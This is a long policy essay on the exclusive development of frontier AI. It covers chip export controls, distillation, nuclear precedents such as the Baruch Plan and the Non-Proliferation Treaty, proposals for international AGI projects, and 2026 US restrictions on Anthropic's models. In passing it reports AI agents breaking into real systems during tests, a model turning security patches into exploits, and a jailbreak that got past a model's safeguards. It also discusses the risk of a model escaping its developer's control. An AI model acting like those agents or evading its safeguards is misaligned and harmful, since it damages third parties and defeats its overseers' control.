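The uranium precedent is a reason for caution. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's best ore and expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union made do with poorer ore from its own territory and Eastern Europe. Chinese AI companies are similarly trying to make do with Huawei's chips, which are much slower than the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend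 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

Computing power is also very unevenly spread among developers. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Poorer laboratories can invent more efficient methods, but richer ones can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Ho doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier.

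A developer with much less compute than the leaders can build a model that is only slightly behind theirs. GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of AI capability, which combines many test scores into one number, and the gap is well within the margin of error. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model less than six months later. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 (a figure it labels speculative) and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot therefore seems to have roughly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the training compute.

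An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about 4 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $8 million. Experiments and failed runs would cost more, as Ho notes of MiniMax and Zhipu, but hundreds of companies could still afford this.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese laboratories' use of rented American chips in other countries' data centres, which had let them get around export controls. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the new rule requires anyone supplying US chips to a foreign data centre to have a licence if the centre offers Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. By the same rough arithmetic, 750 H100s could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's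 in seven or eight months, with none left over for experiments. They would be far too slow for a much larger model.

The rule seems to be having an effect. Unnamed insiders told Reuters that Zhipu's next large model might slip to 2027, and that the usual six months between Moonshot's main releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. But Moonshot has been renting more capacity in Europe and plans to talk to Chinese chipmakers, according to etnet's *路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), which relays the Reuters report.

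### How AI gets copied

A thief who steals a bomb core gets only one core, and the owner no longer has it, whereas a model's parameters are numbers in a file that can be copied repeatedly while the owner keeps the original. A model with a trillion parameters takes up between half a terabyte and two terabytes, depending on how precisely its developer stores them, and fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Once a developer has published that file, no law can recover every copy. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

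Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without having the model itself. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Ho cites an experiment in which researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, into much smaller models. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 and 49.1 per cent. The smaller model kept much more of R1's mathematical ability than of its broad scientific knowledge, so a competitor who wants one narrow skill may be able to copy it cheaply. Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by "several times" but doesn't close it.

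Developers can make distillation harder. According to etnet, defences at Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed down Zhipu and Moonshot, and Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If only one developer had a frontier model and guarded it well, Moonshot would have no other frontier model to distil. This is probably the best practical argument for premise 5, but it supports restricting competitors' access to a model's answers, which doesn't require anyone to stop research.

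Ideas spread too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Both developers had published limited information, but their releases showed others that such systems could be built. GCHQ lost its monopoly on public-key cryptography even though it had kept secret that the technique was possible.

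### Customers and competitors

Almost nobody outside government wants plutonium, but ordinary businesses wanted encryption badly enough to help defeat the export rules, and AI has far more customers than encryption had in the 1990s. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, discusses a congressional report on why American firms use Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs work to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

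OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since most people who use Claude don't go through it. But its figures leave out every company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Either way, a ban would hurt American companies that rely on these models, and they would lobby against it.

Restrictions on American models can make the problem worse. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to advanced models have encouraged companies to adopt China's open ones. A customer who lost access to a model overnight in June would have good reason to prefer an open model, because nobody can withdraw it.

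AI also has more capable competitors than the bomb had in 1945. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap between open-weight and closed models is similar, but estimates vary with the test:

- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
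- AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026.
- Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that tighter controls on chips and distillation could increase the overall lag of Chinese models to nine months.

A lag of four months means that the best open-weight model does about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform, because their developers can train for those tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then really be closer to eight, though some private testers may have run the open models through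 services that made them perform worse.

Even if the American lead is as long as a year, it is shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests, and it can shrink quickly. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, the article reports, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on some important tests. Those tests did not necessarily measure hacking, so the release doesn't show that he was wrong.

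### Could a lockdown last?

In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that governments can take control of frontier AI and keep it. He says modern states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, including missiles and supercomputers. He treats the "Crypto Wars", the fight over encryption, as an exception because cryptography was too hard to contain. He argues that AI depends on huge data centres, fragile investment and the government's goodwill, so frontier companies will accept a lot of control to stay in business, while the government can't risk letting them fail.

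Leicht's more original argument is that AI could help enforce restrictions on AI. A government with the best models could use them to watch for competitors, monitor chips and keep increasing its lead. The printing press gave rulers no comparable way to find other people's presses. Leicht expects this outcome more than he wants it, and would like civilian agencies, legislators and outside organisations to share the power.

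The Indian newspaper Business Standard had already questioned the US government's confidence that it could contain a dangerous model. It pointed out that the plan assumes the laboratories will comply, the technology won't leak and nobody will replicate it, and called these "fairly stringent assumptions".

Leicht has a good answer on compliance, at least for American companies. When the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Anthropic turned off two of its models for everyone. But his answer doesn't apply to Moonshot, which has strong reasons to find another data centre.

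Leaks are a harder objection to dismiss. The NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, and unauthorized users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Restricting research would presumably improve security, but a single theft of a model's parameters could undo years of protection, because the thief could copy them without limit.

Replication is the biggest difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required for a given training run falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 41 in five years, and the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers to stop it. According to Epoch AI, models that ran on consumer hardware in 2025 matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Leicht himself expects today's dangerous capabilities to reach such hardware unless someone intervenes.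 He would reply that better AI makes monitoring easier, and it may. But nobody has shown that AI can find a hidden training run, and better AI would not give the United States the right to inspect a data centre in China.

China might impose a lockdown of its own. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting exports of its best models. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models, the supply of strong open-weight models would shrink a lot. Leicht's prediction would look much more plausible, but two exclusive developers would be racing each other.

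### Delay and prevention

Much of this disagreement is about how long a restriction has to last. Suppose a leading developer reaches some dangerous capability today, and a follower has 1/R of its computing power. If better methods divide the compute needed by a each year, and the follower's own computing power multiplies by g each year, the follower gets there after t years, where:

(a × g)^t = R, so t = log R / log(a × g)

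If R is 10, a is 3 and g is 4, the follower needs about 11 months. If chip controls stop its computing power from growing, g falls to 1 and the wait rises to about 25 months. If a worldwide research restriction also cut a from 3 to 1.5, the wait would be nearly six years. Prevention would require a and g to stay at 1 everywhere, permanently. The formula leaves out theft and distillation, which is probably one reason real lags have been shorter than 11 months.

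Chip controls alone can cause a delay. Making it longer depends on slowing down researchers everywhere, most of whom can work with a few chips and some of whom live in countries that would refuse to take part. The history of cryptography suggests that progress in research is much harder to control than growth in chips.

A delay can still be useful if it gives defenders a head start. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

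Controls on chips and on access to the best models can probably provide that kind of head start while leaving others free to do research. Supporters of exclusive development usually want a longer one, so that everyone else waits until the responsible developer has learned to make AI safe. Nobody knows how long that would take. The restriction might hold for a year, but if the work takes ten, followers would probably catch up first unless China and most other countries with large data centres agreed to enforce the same restriction on themselves.

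## Rules that exempt the state that makes them

Premise 6 is that the state may fairly exempt itself from the rules it makes. Exclusive development always exempts someone from the restriction, usually the government that wrote it or a firm working for that government. But China is unlikely to ban its own companies from training frontier models if the United States keeps training them.

### When an exemption is fair

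To prevent shootings, many countries forbid shopkeepers from carrying guns but let police officers carry them. Officers need guns to stop violent people, train to use them and may have to justify every shot in court, so the exemption follows from their job. A cod quota that exempted only the country that drafted it would be harder to defend, because that country's boats would deplete the stock as fast as anyone else's. If there were enough of them, the cod might disappear despite the quota.

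If the stated reason for a rule applies equally to the party it exempts, the exemption needs its own justification. Ambulances, for example, may break speed limits because a patient may die if they slow down, even though a speeding ambulance can kill a pedestrian as easily as any other van. Laws therefore usually limit the exemption to emergencies, and a reckless ambulance driver can still go to prison.

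Whether a government can justify exempting itself from its own restrictions on AI research depends on which danger they address. If the danger is that a terrorist will use a model to design a virus, an exemption for an elected government may be justified, because the government probably isn't planning an attack and may need the model to prepare a defence. If the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, the exemption seems harder to justify, because a model doesn't become easier to control when civil servants train it. The UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked real targets, as the companies' agents did. If the danger is that whoever owns the best AI will gain too much power, the reason for the restriction applies more strongly to a state than to a company, because the state already has an army.

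Someone who mainly fears terrorists therefore has a fairly good case for exempting the state, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has a poor one unless they can show that the state is much more competent than everyone else. They could still argue that an enemy will build the technology first if the state holds back. But that would justify an exemption only while the enemy was trying to build it, and only for work that would help against that enemy.

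### European exclusions for defence and research

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for other risky ones. It does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under *Article 2*, as worded in AI Act Explorer, this exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies.

AI Act Explorer's *Recital 24* reproduces the part of the preamble that explains the exemption. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and the drafters considered international law a more appropriate way to regulate lethal force. They argued that others should write the rules for military AI, without claiming that it is any safer.

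For example, the Act bans AI that builds facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. People lose as much privacy when an intelligence agency does this as when a company does, so the reason for the ban applies to both. The exclusion leaves people unprotected unless the agency's own country has a good law on the subject.

The Act's exclusion is also narrower than it first looks. A company that sells one system to both an army and a hospital has to follow the Act, and so does a police force that borrows a system from the army. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, so a defence contract probably doesn't exempt a frontier developer from its duties.

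The Act exempts national security but regulates public security, and an agency looking for terrorists could describe its work as either. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. In 2020 the EU's highest court decided that governments couldn't avoid EU privacy law just by citing national security when they ordered telecoms companies to hand over customers' data.

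The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, has opened for signature a separate treaty with a broader exclusion. It leaves out national defence altogether. On national security, a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention", on the understanding that it still respects human rights, other international law and its own democratic institutions. The drafters had little choice about defence, because the organisation's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work, as the European Commission (2025) explains.

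They had more choice about national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) had argued against such an exemption, pointing out that other human-rights treaties let governments restrict rights for national security only through clear laws that are necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's older human-rights convention works like this, and in 2021 its court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated it. Britain still has an intelligence service, so a treaty can evidently bind such agencies without shutting them down.

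The AI convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one, by the EU in May 2026.

Both texts also exempt research, which exclusive development would restrict. The AI Act doesn't cover models built and used solely for scientific research, or research and testing before a product reaches the market. Recital 25, also on AI Act Explorer, explains this as respect for the freedom of science. The convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a government cited these texts as a precedent for exempting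 its army, they would also be a precedent for not restricting university research.

A supporter of research restrictions could fairly reply that the Act's drafters had ordinary products in mind. A recruitment program harms nobody until an employer uses it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Act's research exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", though that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape. The risk of harm during testing is a good reason to regulate dangerous tests, but it doesn't support exempting the state, because a government laboratory running the same test would pose the same risk.

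### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the offer to a report by government advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic weapons, but countries would keep their civilian reactors and research. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could seize most of them if the agreement collapsed.

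Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, made it harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its resources before the Americans revealed anything comparable. In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, sent his government the text of Baruch's promise that, once a system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

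An American bomb could destroy a city as thoroughly as a Soviet one, so the reason for the Baruch Plan applied to the United States too. Baruch answered that the American exemption would be temporary. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of the stages as a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up so little at first that it would lose little by withdrawing halfway through. By then it would also have learned a lot about the Soviet Union's resources. A promise to end an exemption does little to reassure a rival if the exempt country can stop the process first.

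OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the Americans wanted to disarm last because they feared Soviet troops in Europe while their own forces were rapidly demobilising. The Soviet counter-proposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch's speech, was unfair to the United States instead. It would have banned atomic weapons and required all existing ones to be destroyed within three months, while letting the Soviet Union keep its veto and each country punish its own violators. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

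In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a way to keep the American monopoly. Soviet cables in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, show how carefully Molotov and Stalin prepared their position. One of their scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had warned that seeming to oppose any verification made the Soviet Union look weak. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection.

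This didn't satisfy the Americans. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that they had demanded inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, then decided it was useless unless an international body also owned the raw materials. The complaint isn't quite fair, since Oppenheimer's group had called inspection insufficient in March. But the paper's description of the proposed authority as a trust dominated by the United States is easier to understand, because the Soviet Union had few reliable allies at the UN and would have lost most votes without a veto.

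Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. At the end of that year, ten countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union would veto the proposals in the Security Council.

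In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI sees the failure as evidence that countries won't give up sovereignty even when they should. That is only part of the explanation, because the plan required the Soviet Union to give up more sovereignty than the United States, and to do so sooner. The unequal terms gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse a plan he would have refused anyway. A future Chinese leader might be more willing to compromise than Stalin was, and then the terms would matter much more.

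### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member had to promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV protects their right to civilian nuclear research and power. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

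The treaty partly passes the test. Its preamble states the belief that the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely. If each additional nuclear power adds to the danger, that is a reason to stop a sixth country, and it doesn't apply in quite the same way to five that already have weapons. But the cut-off date had nothing to do with how responsible any country was. China qualified by testing a weapon in 1964, two years before the chaos of the Cultural Revolution began.

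Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary, but none of the five has come close to disarming. The world's stockpile kept growing after the treaty took effect in 1970, and peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other. The last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, and China has been building more weapons.

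India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected especially to the members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which in his view made the privilege of the five recognized nuclear powers permanent. He asked why nuclear deterrence wouldn't work for India if it kept the West safe.

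Singh applied much the same test, and the nuclear powers have no good reply if they claim that their own weapons make the world safer. They have a better reply if they admit that every nuclear arsenal is dangerous and argue that more arsenals would be worse. Pakistan's tests, which came 17 days after India's first, supported that argument. An unfair exemption can still be less dangerous than letting everyone have the same weapons, though the fairest remedy would have been for the five powers to disarm.

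The treaty's record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It's hard to say how much the treaty itself limited the spread of weapons, because Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and American pressure helped to end South Korea's and Taiwan's programmes.

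Countries can accept unequal rules for decades if they get something in return. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs, and they lost little economically because they could still have nuclear power. A treaty reserving frontier AI models for one country would offer a worse deal. It would forbid the kind of peaceful research that Article IV of the nuclear treaty protects, and it would deny other countries a technology useful to hospitals and factories.

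Accepting second place might also be a greater military sacrifice in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, so a few hundred can deter an enemy with thousands. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops adding to a country's power. A country that accepted permanent second place in AI might fall further behind every year.

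### How rivals may see a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence or protect it from Chinese spies. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a big enough lead that they could use some of that time to make AI safe. They could then offer China a share of the benefits if it agreed not to compete.

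That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long-term contracts for leading companies and did not propose banning anyone else's work, though that might not have reassured Chinese officials.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against this kind of plan in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They say the assumptions behind the race also show why it is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Racing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten American democracy.

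Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a country values restraint by both sides at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that its rival holds back, then:

- Holding back is worth 4p.
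- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2.

Holding back is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above two-thirds. If a government exempted its own national project from the rules it proposes for others, a rival would have good reason to put p near zero.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Most of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much racing alone is worth. He thinks winning would be much better than trusting an authoritarian government to keep an agreement, while Katzke and Futerman doubt anyone could win safely. The models in *Racing to the Precipice* and later papers can't settle this disagreement because they take the value of winning as given.

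Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any country that seeks AI dominance to face sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They think this threat could deter the major powers from trying, and call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But they would keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, which would again create two classes of country, with the United States and China both in the privileged one.

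Their plan is weakest where it relies on each side seeing what the other is doing. Satellites can spot a missile launch, but a breakthrough in training might look like routine work at a data centre. A government could miss a real bid for dominance, or attack because it imagined one. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem, since the secrecy that protected his project from spies would encourage China to assume the worst.

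In July 2026, a few weeks after the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Business Standard relayed reports that suggest how China might respond to American restrictions. Besides the talks about limiting exports of China's best models, officials reportedly wanted to control who could invest in its AI startups. They had already ordered Moonshot to seek approval before taking foreign venture capital. Legal scholars were discussing a law that could keep frontier systems inside China or withhold them from the public.

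The scholars had met a few months before the July article, and so probably before the American order, which makes it less likely that this was retaliation. The column also leaves open whether Beijing was worried about security or was protecting its industry. American officials would probably suspect the second, and Chinese officials would suspect the same of the American order.

### A ban without exceptions

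Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed removing the exemption. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He wanted China to see that the United States was trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage. The only exception he was inclined to make was for AI trained solely on biology problems, without internet text, and he was willing to drop it if it complicated matters. That exception passes the test because it depends on how dangerous the system is, not on who owns it.

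Nobody could accuse a country that followed this rule of trying to keep AI for itself. But Yudkowsky also thought that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war. Only a few countries could carry out such a strike on a well-defended target, so although the rule would be the same for everyone, its enforcement would depend on the great powers, which would be very hard to punish if they broke it.

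The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets out a similar idea in detailed legal terms. It has no exemption for governments, so its research limits bind a defence laboratory as much as a company. On paper, it meets the test better than any other proposal discussed here, because governments are no more able than companies to control superintelligence.

It would still leave some countries better off than others. Existing models could stay in service, including GPT-5, which by Epoch AI's rough estimate took 66 times as much compute as a new training run could legally use. The United States, including its army, could therefore keep using models that no country could legally match by training a new one. This is a bit like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. Countries without such models might ask the United States to share access or switch the models off, though they could also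 use the best open-weight models.

Limits on research also create a problem for enforcement, because inspectors can't recognise forbidden research without understanding it. A small group of officials would know more about dangerous methods than anyone else was allowed to learn. This exemption looks more like letting police officers carry guns than like a state exempting its own fishing fleet from a catch limit, as long as the inspectors come from several countries and may not train AI models themselves.

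Rules this fair would require the strongest countries to give up the most. American companies would lose the business of building better models, and the US government would lose its lead. The US and China would both have to let foreigners inspect their data centres, including military ones. The American government had shown no interest in this by the autumn of 2026, when President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A serious AI disaster might change that. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments took radical plans for atomic energy seriously in 1946 because they had just seen what the bombs could do.

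### A single international project

Hausenloy and colleagues propose an international consortium, MAGIC, whose members would share the benefits fairly and let other developers keep working on narrow AI (systems that do only one kind of task). This is fairer than a national monopoly because no single government would hold the exemption. But members would have to believe that the consortium was safer than its rivals, not just better supported. Countries outside the consortium would be in the same position as under an American monopoly.

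MAGIC leaves the political questions to others, and the research group Forethought has since tried to answer some of them. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that allies could gain real influence over a few important decisions while the United States ran the project from day to day. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

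Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as founding members. All members would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved them and checked that the resulting model couldn't automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so it would leave far more research unrestricted. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and would hold part of the encrypted models.

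The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whom to exclude, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, since everyone else together would have 48 per cent. To pass one, it would need nearly another 15 per cent of the votes, almost exactly the share the other eight founders would hold together.

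China could join as an ordinary member, but even if it bought all of the 23 per cent on offer to new members, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It could also stay outside and receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would respect its sovereignty, provided it did not train its own frontier models without permission. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

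Forethought explains elsewhere that those promises matter because countries that feared the project would turn into a world government might steal its models, cut corners to catch up or bomb its data centres. But a promise about sovereignty is only as reliable as other countries' ability to enforce it, and they might have lost that ability by the time the project succeeded.

The history of Intelsat supports both sides. The American company Comsat held about 61 per cent of it when it began in 1964 under interim terms, and other countries joined anyway because they wanted satellites. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced American control, which makes Intelsat a good precedent for an unequal arrangement becoming fairer. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. That rivalry did no harm, but a rival superintelligence project would restore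 the race that an international project is supposed to prevent.

Forethought's plan is more feasible than MAGIC or a complete ban because it requires so little of the United States. The Netherlands and Japan could also bargain for a place, since American chipmaking depends on their equipment. The plan's author supports it only tentatively and has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary companies now seem more likely to make AI safe without it. Another piece in the series suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, and leaving others free to work on the rest. This would give outsiders less to resent, though the piece's author isn't sure developers could separate those abilities. Narrower limits also wouldn't change the voting shares, and an American share small enough to satisfy China would probably be too small for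 the United States.

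## Who may use and study frontier models: United States policy in 2026

While plans for an international project had not been carried out, the US government was already deciding who could use the models American companies had built. Its main measures in 2026 restricted deployment and use, but did not forbid any American company to train a frontier model or publish research. For two weeks in June, one of them also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from the company's best models.

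### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked companies to give the government their most capable models 90 days before release, but Trump abandoned it in May. The signed order asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The text in the Federal Register sets out a voluntary process:

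1. Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners.

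The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A company that joins the scheme accepts a delay in deployment but can keep training models and publishing research. To make use of the delay, the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, in some cases including the covered models, and creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

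Section 3(c) of the order says that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios reports that David Sacks secured this approach because he thought licensing would help the biggest laboratories capture their regulators. But the disclaimer covers only that section of the order, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already had, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used against Anthropic ten days later.

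### The Commerce letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

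Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence, without the public consultation that new rules usually require. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

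Officials said they had tried milder measures first. One told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In an interview, a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

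The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later said similarly that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). This is the argument for giving defenders a head start. It can justify a short restriction on access, but only if the restricted model can do something that attackers can't already do with another model.

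### What Amazon's researchers found

The trusted partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's security researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it, and that Lutnick's letter followed within about a day.

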